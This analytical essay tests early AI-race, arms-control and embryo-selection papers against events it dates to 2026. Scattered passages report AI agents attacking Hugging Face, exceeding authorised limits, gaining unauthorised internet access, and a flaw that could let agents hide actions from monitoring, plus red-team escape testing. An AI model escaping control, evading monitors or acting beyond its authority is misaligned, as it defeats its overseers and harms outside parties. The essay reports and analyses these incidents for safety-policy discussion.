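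Other precautions do cost time or money. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company delaying a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, a Russian news report, gives OpenAI's estimate that monitoring its most capable models adds about 20% to the computing needed to run them. If that increase applied to all of a company's computing, and training compute grew fivefold a year, the company would need about six weeks to make up the difference. Six weeks is a long time in an industry with such short leads, so µ may be low enough for cutting corners to matter.

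The model's assumption that only the winner causes harm seems to have held up worst. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any team had won the race. A company in third place could have a similar accident, and Emery and colleagues' version of the model suggests that this possibility makes every competitor less careful.

### Do companies sacrifice safety to stay ahead?

There is some direct evidence that competition makes people less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponents' last move. This fits the private-information result, in which weaker teams take more risks, but it doesn't show that a company's board would behave the same way. In another model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately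 hostile state that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

AI companies have worried about this problem for years. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes the concern in OpenAI's Charter that late-stage AGI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions".

The clearest sign of racing is a change Anthropic made to its safety policy in February 2026. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is close to the model's public-information case, where the leading team takes more precautions when its lead is larger. A policy is weaker evidence than an unsafe release,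 but this one shows that the company's caution explicitly depended on its rivals.

Later that year, companies did slow down. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and its work on Astra. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

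OpenAI also paused training its most capable models in September, after one of them got limited access to the internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that reinforcement learning resumed 11 days later, on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and they found flaws that OpenAI then fixed. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), an earlier review by the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

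These pauses are good evidence that companies will accept some delay, and OpenAI did not wait for its rivals to stop too. But the pauses were short, and they followed failures that were already causing OpenAI trouble. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company that accepted a delay of several months to reduce a danger that had not yet hurt it would be much stronger evidence against the model. Short pauses do not contradict the 2013 paper, since its teams usually take some precautions. With two teams and private information, the winner in the example is 67% safe on average.

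Employees of the leading companies have described the pressure they work under in similar terms. In July 2026 many of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. They asked the American government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports more than 1,200 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and notes some disagreement among them. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

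John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed partly to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. That knowledge could matter a great deal if the industry is in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where firms slow down only if they expect their rivals to.

Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay calling for a slower pace. The four biggest AI companies endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators office space, laptops and continuous access to their work. The companies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from democratic governments. Eventually, governments would seek wider international agreements.

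Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Neither company offered to limit its speed alone. The model would predict this pattern, since admitting evaluators slows a company only a little, while limiting its progress could lose it the lead. Amodei argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage. His claim is more plausible if rivals slow down as well.

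Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* doubts that AI companies will slow their research, because commercial rivals rarely hold back and both Anthropic and OpenAI hope to raise enormous sums by going public. It compares them to Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, but a company can postpone a share sale without slowing its research.

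American competition law is another obstacle. Holland & Knight warns that regulators or courts could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a deal between competitors to restrict output or innovation. Competition authorities could also scrutinize a merger between teams, which the 2013 paper suggested. Altman said that companies didn't need an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. A company can monitor its own agents or invite evaluators without one, but it would take a legal risk by agreeing with rivals to limit how fast they develop AI.

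## Arms control between states: the 2009 argument

AI companies have asked governments to help them slow down, but governments also compete with each other. By 2009 several writers feared that software able to design its own successors would change the world too fast for people to supervise it, and they wanted regulation to slow its development. Some people who expected an intelligence explosion replied that regulation would fail because countries would compete, citing failed efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) examined how AI differs from nuclear weapons. According to *Regulation and AI Risk*, a LessWrong reference page by Kaj_Sotala, Niremetal and John_Maxwell, Shulman argued that AI could be so destabilising that world leaders would cooperate more than usual.

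Shulman and Armstrong made the comparison in more detail in their 2011 abstract. They concluded that states would gain more from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to coordinate.

### Why states might race

Shulman and Armstrong worried less about AI weapons than about the pace of invention once an intelligence explosion began. A country with slightly worse drones can still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones. But a state that started an intelligence explosion a few months before its rivals might be many generations of technology ahead by the time they started theirs. With a lead that large, it might be able to disarm a nuclear-armed rival safely.

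The size of the lead depends on how much AI speeds up research:

lead in years of ordinary progress = head start in years × speed-up

A six-month head start equals 25 years of research at the normal pace if research runs 50 times as fast, but only one year if it runs twice as fast.

Countries have had longer head starts than this. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, even though Soviet spies had infiltrated the Manhattan Project and Britain had formally taken part in it.

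The gap between American and Chinese AI developers is shorter. ChinaTalk puts it at six to seven months, partly because the Chinese developers can follow American work closely. Any government that accepts the argument therefore has a reason to impose secrecy. But the speed-up is still small. METR's figure for progress at Anthropic was 1.9 times the ordinary rate, so a gap of six and a half months would be worth about a year of ordinary progress, even if military technology had sped up as much as AI has. A year's lead would not normally let one nuclear power disarm another, so the claim about decisive advantage remains open.

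### Accidents during development

Nuclear weapons are dangerous mainly when used, but an AI project could cause a global disaster during development. The closest nuclear precedent is the Manhattan Project, whose scientists considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Informal calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable, and a more formal analysis confirmed it only after the tests. Shulman and Armstrong argued that because the scientists thought the risk was so low, the episode is little evidence of whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a larger risk.

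"Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions" argued that the risk from AI was not easy to dismiss. A program might behave well in safety tests while weak and cause great harm once powerful. Everyone would share the danger, but the benefits of being first would go mostly to one country. A state in a hurry could give its AI more computing power to run it faster or in more copies, but people could then no longer check its work in detail. The states least worried about the risk would also be the most likely to take the lead.

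The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was an accident of this kind, though far smaller. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman later included the same trade-off between speed and safety in their race model.

### What makes a treaty attractive, and what makes it fragile

These dangers give states strong reasons to agree on arms control. A new nuclear power is a limited threat to a country that has its own deterrent or a nuclear-armed ally, whereas a project capable of starting an intelligence explosion would threaten every country. But AI also promises better health and greater wealth, so Shulman and Armstrong thought governments would need strong evidence of very high risks in the near future before they banned it.

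Cheating would also be harder to punish. Other countries can impose sanctions on a state after they catch it breaking a nuclear treaty, but a state that had secretly completed an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to ignore them. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let *G* be what a state gains by cheating successfully, *P* the penalty if others catch it in time, and *p* the chance that they do. Cheating doesn't pay if

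*p* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *P*)

If the gain from cheating equals the penalty for being caught, inspectors need a better than 50% chance of catching a cheat to deter cheating. If the gain is 99 times the penalty, they need better than 99%. A government that feared an accident would expect to gain less by cheating, so good evidence of danger would make a treaty easier to enforce as well as to sign.

Shulman and Armstrong hoped that early AI systems might eventually help with enforcement, as in Shulman's proposal for teams of copied inspectors. Those systems would themselves have to be safe.

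The nuclear record offers some encouragement, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 now has 191 parties, according to the notes in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It. But that treaty mainly stops other countries from acquiring weapons the major powers already have. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The lack of such an example is strong evidence that an agreement between the United States and China to limit their own AI would be unusual, though earlier technologies did not carry the same risk of accidents.

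### Did they foresee the data centres?

Shulman and Armstrong pointed out that nuclear weapons require rare materials and large, specialised equipment. They thought AI research requires only skilled researchers and computers, so inspectors would have to monitor scientists and computers throughout every participating country. Kaj_Sotala and colleagues report that the legal scholar John McGinnis went further in 2010, arguing that people could do the research in a garage.

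Nobody could train a leading language model in a garage today. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take 100 days on about 145,000 chips if each sustained 4 × 10^14 useful FLOPS, roughly the rate of an H100. A data centre that large needs its own power supply and is hard to hide, and inspectors could count most of the chips as they left TSMC's factories.

So Shulman and Armstrong were right that inspectors would need to monitor computers, but they did not expect the important ones to be so few and so easy to spot. The regulation scholar Matthew Scherer came closer in 2015. According to Kaj_Sotala and colleagues, he thought the growing role of governments and large corporations in AI research could make it possible to regulate that research.

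Treaty proposals now use this concentration. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research but leave people free to use existing safe AI. They treat verification as key to the plan because the parties don't trust each other.

Restricting research matters because a fixed limit on computing becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year, the 100-day run that needs 145,000 chips now would need about 5,400 three years from now. A limit on chips alone would therefore have to keep falling. But restricting research requires much of the intrusive monitoring of scientists that Shulman and Armstrong described.

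Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing, since the same data centre can train a new model or serve customers with an old one. In a talk on the MIRI proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, the speaker acknowledged that dangerous AI work is difficult to distinguish from harmless work. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* warns that some verification problems may have no technical solution.

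Nuclear negotiators had a similar difficulty. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. That summer they signed a narrower treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where they were hardest to detect. An AI treaty might likewise start with the largest training runs, which inspectors could find, and exempt smaller experiments.

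### Chip controls and summit agreements

American restrictions on chip sales to China resemble non-proliferation more than arms control, because they limit a rival without limiting the United States. The Commerce Department tightened them on 16 November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese organisations can rent computing power. The best chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's H200, which is less powerful than the company's leading products. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips.

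Meanwhile, in September the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, and China's State Council called them the AI dialogue. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so his use of it doesn't show that he expects an intelligence explosion.

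Before the two presidents met again in November, Bessent described plans to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement. According to the more general Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), President Xi Jinping told Trump that their countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

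The military agreement covers the use of AI in war, which Shulman and Armstrong considered the smaller problem. The incident channel and the exchange of testing methods are more relevant to accidents during development. Neither limits how powerful an AI either country may build, and the country responsible for an incident must be willing to warn the other.

No binding limit seems close. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The White House's accord of 29 September was voluntary, and was with leading American technology companies rather than other states. So far, Shulman and Armstrong's prediction that states would struggle to coordinate has held up better than the hope that AI's unusual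 dangers would lead them to cooperate.

### Have states started to race?

There is a good case that they have. The American government restricts China's access to the most important input, and Bessent has called a technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), security researchers also consider whether AGI would transform the nuclear balance or mainly give more people the means to cause destruction. If it mainly gave more people those means, a lead of a few months would be worth less than Shulman and Armstrong feared, and the United States and China would have a stronger shared interest in keeping dangerous models from others.

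But private companies built the leading American systems, largely to sell them. Shulman and Armstrong expected states that took AI seriously to secure control of any system capable of starting an intelligence explosion. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, an essay that cites Shulman's paper, predicted that the American military would at some point confiscate such a project from a company like Google or Goldman Sachs, unless the military was already secretly ahead. No government is publicly known to have confiscated a leading AI company's project.

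Some government policies also fit poorly with a winner-take-all race. American officials would be unlikely to license the H200 chip to China, their main rival, if they were convinced that AI would soon let one country disarm all the others. Xi has promoted open-source AI, The Daily Jagran reports, although publishing models lets rivals use them. Both governments treat AI as important to national power, but these choices suggest that neither expects a lead of a few months to be decisive.

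Governments could change their minds quickly, but perhaps without leaving enough time for a treaty. Kaj_Sotala and colleagues cite a 2012 argument by Goertzel and Pitt that governments might not regulate AGI until an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that made it obvious to the public and policymakers that AGI was possible. Goertzel and Pitt warned that human-level AI might follow soon afterwards, while negotiating a new kind of arms control treaty would take considerably longer.

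## Selecting embryos for intelligence as a rival to AI

A treaty on AI would give researchers more time to make it safe. Some of the same forecasters wondered whether smarter researchers could use that time better, and The Uncertain Future had included a question for users about how much enhancement might speed up science. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) examined one way to produce such researchers, by choosing the most promising embryo during in vitro fertilisation (IVF).

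MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), a blog post announcing the preprint, explains the institute's interest in embryo selection. MIRI thought that a more powerful version of the technique, in which laboratories repeat the selection over several generations, might raise human intelligence enough to change whether "Friendly AI", its name for AI with reliably good aims, was built before any other kind of AGI. Apart from brain emulation, MIRI knew of no other enhancement that might have such a large effect.

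MIRI did not know whether the effect of selecting embryos for intelligence would be good. Smarter people might be wiser and more careful. But MIRI also thought that work on AGI was easier to divide among many people than work on Friendly AI, so a sudden supply of brilliant researchers might speed up AGI more than the work of making it safe.

### Choosing the best of a batch

During IVF, doctors collect eggs, fertilise them in a laboratory and implant one or more of the resulting embryos. Before implantation, the laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo and read its DNA. Doctors already used this to avoid diseases caused by a single faulty gene. Intelligence is harder to predict, because thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny effect on it. Geneticists estimate these effects from the DNA and test results of large numbers of people, then add up the effects of an embryo's variants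 to get a "polygenic score". Parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score, without any editing of its DNA.

The average gain over a randomly chosen embryo is

gain = spread × expected best of *n*

The spread is the standard deviation of the embryos' predicted IQs, which Shulman and Bostrom set at 7.5 points. The expected best of *n* is the average number of standard deviations by which the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve exceeds the mean.

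| Embryos to choose from | Expected best, in standard deviations | Average gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 |

Having a hundred times as many embryos, 1,000 instead of 10, only about doubles the gain.

The paper's standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points assumes a score that perfectly captures the effect of every common genetic variant, which no score did in 2014 or does now. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the whole population, so its variance is 225. If common variants account for half of that variance, and half of their effect shows up as differences between siblings, the variance left to select on is about 56, which gives a standard deviation of 7.5. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, calls this figure conservative because siblings' IQs have a standard deviation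 of 7 to 11 points, but part of that variation comes from upbringing and luck, which nobody can select for.

The table also assumes that the chosen embryo becomes a baby. It may not survive freezing or may fail to implant, and the parents then have to use their second or third choice. A typical IVF cycle produces about five usable embryos, so the table's gains for choosing from 100 or 1,000 embryos could not be achieved without a new source of eggs.

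Shulman and Bostrom concluded that embryo selection alone might have significant effects over the next 50 years, but probably not drastic ones.

### Several generations in a laboratory

They expected much larger effects from "iterated embryo selection". The Effective Altruism Forum's reference page on the topic credits the idea to Shulman in 2009. A laboratory would select the best embryos, take stem cells from them, turn those cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and then select again. Each round would take perhaps six months, compared with about two decades for a human generation.

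Five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten would add about 58 IQ points in two and a half years if each round added the full 11.5. The real gain would be smaller, because each round reduces the genetic variation available to the next. The genetic score used to choose embryos might also stop predicting intelligence for embryos unlike anyone in the data used to build it.

Shulman and Bostrom saw other disadvantages. Breeding from a few embryos would bring out harmful recessive genes, so the laboratory would need many donors or would have to use some of its selection to remove those genes. Either way, the children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them, which might put parents off. But many families could share the cost of producing one set of highly selected embryos.

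### What the scores can predict now

The gain from selection grows with the square root of the variance that a score explains, so a score has to explain four times as much to double the gain. If the IQs of siblings have a standard deviation of 10.6 points (15 ÷ √2), then

gain = expected best of *n* × 10.6 × √(share of the variance between siblings that the score explains)

Shulman and Bostrom's 7.5-point spread is equivalent to a share of 50%.

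Later estimates were much lower at first. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis using data from 2016, estimated that choosing among ten embryos could gain at most 9 IQ points from common variants, and about 3 using the best genetic score then available. The gain fell to between 0.4 and 0.7 points after allowing for the eggs and embryos that IVF patients lose. In 2019 geneticists simulated embryos using the DNA of real couples and of artificially paired people. Choosing among ten embryos raised IQ by at most three points, according to Neuroscience News' *Simulations suggest embryo selection based on traits like height or IQ*, while Medical Xpress (2019) reports a gain of 2.5 points from choosing among five.

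Scores have improved since then. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), a reposted news article, describes a model that Nucleus Genomics released in September 2026. The company used genetic data from about 500,000 people and tested the score on about 40,000 siblings. Nucleus says the score explains 19% of the differences in cognitive ability between siblings. By the formula above, that gives 7.1 points from ten embryos and 5.4 from five, which agrees with the company's figures of about 7 and 5.

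| Estimate for the best of ten embryos | IQ points |
|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, with a perfect score | 11.5 |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, ceiling for common variants | 9 |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, best score in 2016 | about 3 |
| Simulations reported in 2019 | about 3 |
| Nucleus, 2026 | about 7 |

Nucleus advertised the model as worth 14 points, but that is the gap between the best and worst embryos in a batch of ten. Parents who would otherwise have implanted one at random gain half that, or 7 points, on average. The score may also have little room to improve. Nucleus says it captures about 62% of the common genetic variance. If that percentage and the 19% are on the same scale, a perfect score would explain about 31% of the differences between siblings and give 9 points from ten embryos, the same as the ceiling from 2016. Larger gains would require finding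 the effects of rare variants or making more eggs.

*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, an essay critical of the industry, simulates 100,000 families and finds a gain of 6 points from ten embryos, an independent estimate close to the company's. It compares this gain with the 8 points by which a person's score typically changes on a retest a month later. The comparison shows that parents could never see the benefit in a single child, but the benefit could still be real, because random variation in test results averages out over many children and a genetic gain would not.

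### Companies and their critics

Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* names four companies that sell polygenic selection: Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus. Nucleus screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predicts traits including intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*. Herasight predicts height, longevity and IQ, though Stein (2026), in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*, describes experts' doubts about these predictions. City News Service's *Super babies?* reports that a full cycle of sequencing, scoring and selection costs $50,000 to $200,000 and that the number of screened children worldwide was in the hundreds in 2025.

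The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that doctors should not yet use polygenic screening. *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (Ishii, 2026) suggests that governments consider banning it, perhaps with a later exception for serious diseases that develop in adulthood. But *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) acknowledges that scientists disagree about how much the technology can do.

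One of their objections is that a polygenic score can reflect social circumstances. Genetically similar people often live in the same places and have similar incomes, so a variant may appear to raise intelligence when it is merely common in rich areas. Testing a score on siblings, as Nucleus did, removes much of this problem because siblings usually grow up in the same home. It doesn't help families whose ancestry is missing from the data. The siblings in Nucleus's test were of European ancestry, and scores built on data from people of that ancestry work less well for others.

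A week before Nucleus launched its model, the American advertising industry's watchdog told the company to stop implying that it could accurately identify the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal. The watchdog had a good point even if the company's statistics are right. With a score that explains 19% of the variance, the higher-scoring of two siblings would have the higher ability only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Identifying the best of ten is much harder. Selecting on such a score could still raise the average ability of a large group.

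*Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, notes that most of the evidence comes from models rather than clinical results. That will take a long time to change, because the first child born after polygenic selection is only about six. The average gain may also be smaller than the models suggest if parents have other priorities. In the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight discusses why most parents don't simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ.

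The 2014 paper was roughly right about the size of the effect from ordinary selection. Its estimate of 11.5 IQ points was too high, but the best current claim is more than half of that, and in 2019 few people expected even 7 points. The paper's 50-year forecast period runs until 2064. Its prediction that the effects would be "not drastic" is consistent with the few hundred children born from selected embryos so far.

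### Eggs from stem cells

The technology for repeated selection has been much slower to arrive. The Uncertain Future cited a 2008 report in which the Hinxton Group, a panel of experts, predicted that scientists would derive eggs and sperm from stem cells between 2013 and 2018. Researchers have made steady progress, mostly in rats and mice, but City News Service still describes making human eggs from stem cells as early-stage research. It mentions Conception, a start-up backed by Sam Altman that is trying to turn blood cells into eggs. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus, quoted in *iterated embryo selection*, was that the first baby from such eggs or sperm would be born by 2033.

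Laboratories might also obtain eggs by maturing immature ones from ovarian tissue. *Methods for strong human germline engineering* describes this as a likely way forward but says it needs more people and money. Hundreds of eggs from one woman would make the lower rows of the 2014 table possible without repeated selection.

A single birth would not show that repeated selection was ready, because a laboratory would have to take cells through the whole cycle several times without damaging them. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* points out that progress in this field follows no trend a forecaster could extend, and that human cloning, which many people once thought was close, has never happened as far as anyone knows.

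Public opposition might fade faster than the technical problems. In 2004 only 28% of Americans approved of selecting embryos for strength or intelligence, but Shulman and Bostrom noted that most Americans also disapproved of IVF until the first IVF baby was born, then came to approve of it.

### Waiting for the children to grow up

A child from an embryo selected at the end of 2026 would be born in 2027 and turn 22 in 2049. Most people start research no earlier than about 22, and a doctorate would take until the early 2050s. Repeated selection would take longer. If laboratories could begin it in 2033 and finished five rounds in two and a half years, the first children would be born in 2036 and turn 22 in 2058.

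In 2014 this delay was a drawback, but it did not rule the approach out. The Winter Intelligence survey's median date for human-level AI was 2050, and researchers starting work by then would have had to be selected as embryos by about 2027. That left 13 years to develop the technology. If Hassabis's latest date of 2028 or 2029 is right, the embryos would have had to be selected in 2005 or 2006, before anyone had a useful score. Even the median of 2047 from AI Impacts' 2023 survey would have required selection by 2024.

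Selection would also have to produce enough of these children to make a difference. Small gains matter most at the extremes, which is why they interested people who wanted better scientists. About 1.35 people in 1,000 have an IQ above 145. If selection raised a group's average by 7 points, that share would quadruple to about 5.7 in 1,000. But this adds only about four such people per thousand selected children, while ordinary American births include nearly 5,000 a year. The calculation assumes average parents. Rich technology executives may not be average, but a few hundred children would still be too few to form a large research workforce, even if their parents were more gifted.

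The speed of AI progress has therefore changed the strategic relevance of embryo selection far more than the size of its effect or the state of the technology has. Genetic data improved the scores, and whether repeated selection works will depend on stem-cell biology. Neither gives a reason to expect selected children to become researchers before human-level AI arrives, if it arrives in the next two decades. AI companies can add researchers more quickly by running agents. Anthropic's platform had 30,000 of them in August 2026, whereas a selected child would need 22 years to grow up. MIRI worried that clever new researchers might advance AI faster than they made it safe, and that worry already applies to these agents.

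Enhancement could become relevant again only if AI development paused or stalled for more than twenty years. The ten-year pause that Fithian and Holliday proposed would be too short, because a child whose embryo was selected on the first day would be nine when the pause ended.

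## What the authors and their successors later kept and dropped

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom brought together many subjects from the early papers, including embryo selection, brain emulation, evolution, hardware overhang and races between developers. By then he and his colleagues had begun to revise some of these ideas, and Shulman later revised several more.

### Five routes to superintelligence

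Bostrom defined a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains of interest. Katja Grace's notes for an online reading group, *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* and *SRG 4*, summarise his assessment of five ways to reach it.

| Route | Bostrom's assessment in 2014 |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | The path is unclear, and progress may come in a sudden jump. |
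| Whole brain emulation | It will probably work after enough gradual progress, very roughly by mid-century. |
| Biological enhancement | It will probably work too. Genetic methods might produce a population whose average member is cleverer than anyone who has ever lived. |
| Brain-computer interfaces | They are unlikely to be enough, because implants carry health risks and struggle to compete with the senses people already have. |
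| Networks and organisations | They are already improving gradually, and a large enough network of people might become superintelligent. |

In a passage quoted in Chen's *From HLAI to Superintelligence* (2023), Bostrom called it "fairly likely" that AI would arrive before emulation, even if emulation research went quickly. He reasoned that researchers with a partial emulation could use what they had learned to build "neuromorphic AI", meaning AI that borrows some of the brain's principles without copying it in detail. The Uncertain Future used the term more narrowly.

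He was right that AI would lead, but language models draw very little on partial emulations. He also expected surprises from AI and steady progress from emulation. So far AI has improved fairly steadily as developers spent more on it, while emulation researchers don't have enough data.

Bostrom gave a shorter account that September in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*. He had no strong opinion about when human-level AI would arrive, and he thought a 50% chance by 2050 was not "entirely crazy". He wrote that programmers could build it without emulating a brain by borrowing principles from the brain, working out a design mathematically, or using brute force, such as running genetic algorithms on enormous computers.

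He hoped for the mathematical approach because it would force programmers to understand their system and might let them prove theorems about its behavior. The other two approaches worried him because they could succeed without much understanding. He thought a lot of hardware could partly make up for a lack of mathematical insight.

Bostrom came closest to describing modern AI when he wrote about the methods he hoped people would avoid. Developers later made language models by combining neural networks and reinforcement learning, both of which he listed among the brain's known principles, with huge amounts of computing, and they can't prove much about the resulting models.

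In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) still divided the field into de novo AI, neuromorphic AI and emulation. Google researchers published the transformer the same year. Language models fit awkwardly into Eth's scheme because their design is loosely inspired by the brain, but they get most of their skills from human writing.

### Second thoughts about emulation and hardware

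In 2010 Sandberg wanted to speed up brain emulation, partly because he expected emulations to be safer than other AI. Bostrom was less sure. According to *Superintelligence 27*, another of Grace's notes, he worried that emulation research would first produce neuromorphic AI, which he considered more dangerous.

Even if emulations came first, people would still face a second transition when somebody built de novo AI. Bostrom thought this second transition might be less abrupt because the emulations would already be numerous and fast. He concluded that emulation would probably make the first transition less dangerous, but its overall effect was unclear once he included the second.

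He was more pessimistic about faster hardware than about emulation. He thought faster chips were probably bad for the long-term future on balance, because they would bring AI sooner, let people build it with less understanding and leave a larger overhang. People alive today might reasonably disagree, since advanced AI could save some of them from dying.

Bostrom also expected better hardware to help small projects, which he thought would take fewer precautions. Cheaper chips help a small team repeat what a large company did several years earlier, but the leading companies increased their spending so quickly that small teams fell further behind the most advanced models.

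### What Shulman changed

In a long interview with Patel in June 2023, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Shulman described how his views had changed. Several ideas from his early papers came up, mostly in a different form.

| Idea | Early version | Version in 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience | A fallback if AI research got stuck | "Not that necessary" | Withdrawn |
| Evolution as evidence | Selection effects might weaken it greatly | They matter little | Altered |
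| Spare hardware | Late software could use a large stock of chips at once | Better software immediately improves every chip already in use | Restated |
| Intelligence explosion | Begins with human-level AI | Begins with weaker AI | Altered |
| Disposable copies | Loyal workers for their owner | Possible allies against their owner | Altered |
| Competing teams | Separate projects race each other | Projects gain a lot by pooling their computers | Altered |

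Shulman recalled that in the 2000s he expected human-level AI around the middle of the century. He thought that if nobody could find the right algorithms, neuroscientists would eventually learn them from the brain. By 2023 he thought neuroscience was not driving AI progress, although researchers sometimes noticed afterwards that a method resembled something in the brain.

Not everyone gave up on emulation. Hanson based his 2016 book on emulations arriving first, and Foresight Institute's *2023 WBE Workshop Report* lists a talk on emulation and AI strategy by Robert Long of the Center for AI Safety. World Finance's *The race to build a mind* calls emulation one of the few truly bottom-up approaches to AGI, but harder to sell to investors than language models.

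#### A forecast based on orders of magnitude

Shulman also described how he used to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. He thought a computer with a tiny fraction of an insect's computing power was very unlikely to reach human level, and that engineers would surely need less computation than a blind rerun of evolution. The computation required probably lay between those two bounds, so he spread his probability fairly evenly over that range, giving weight to 10^25, 10^30 and 10^35 operations.

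With a forecast like this, the probability of AI arriving in a given year depends on how many orders of magnitude training compute grows that year. A little more than half of the orders of magnitude gained between 1952 and 2023 came by 2010. The rest came in the next thirteen years, about four times as fast. Shulman therefore thought the chance of AI arriving per year had become unusually high.

Suppose, to make this concrete, that all the probability lies evenly between 10^25 and 10^35 FLOP:

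- GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which left about 9.7 orders of magnitude.
- Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26, covering another 1.4. The chance of reaching human level between the two was therefore about 14% (1.4 ÷ 9.7).
- If training compute kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, developers would cover half of what remained by about mid-2031.

If the top of the range were 10^41 FLOP instead, the halfway date would be late 2035. Changing the upper limit affects the forecast fairly little, but the forecast depends heavily on rapid growth continuing. Shulman didn't expect that growth to last, because companies can move money and researchers into AI only once. He therefore put much more probability on the following ten years than on later decades. If AI had not arrived by the end of the boom, he expected progress to slow a lot.

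Shulman was recalling what he had believed nearly twenty years earlier, and his 2012 paper with Bostrom gave no date. But the method is consistent with that paper, which treated evolution as a possible way to get AI that would take a very large amount of computation.

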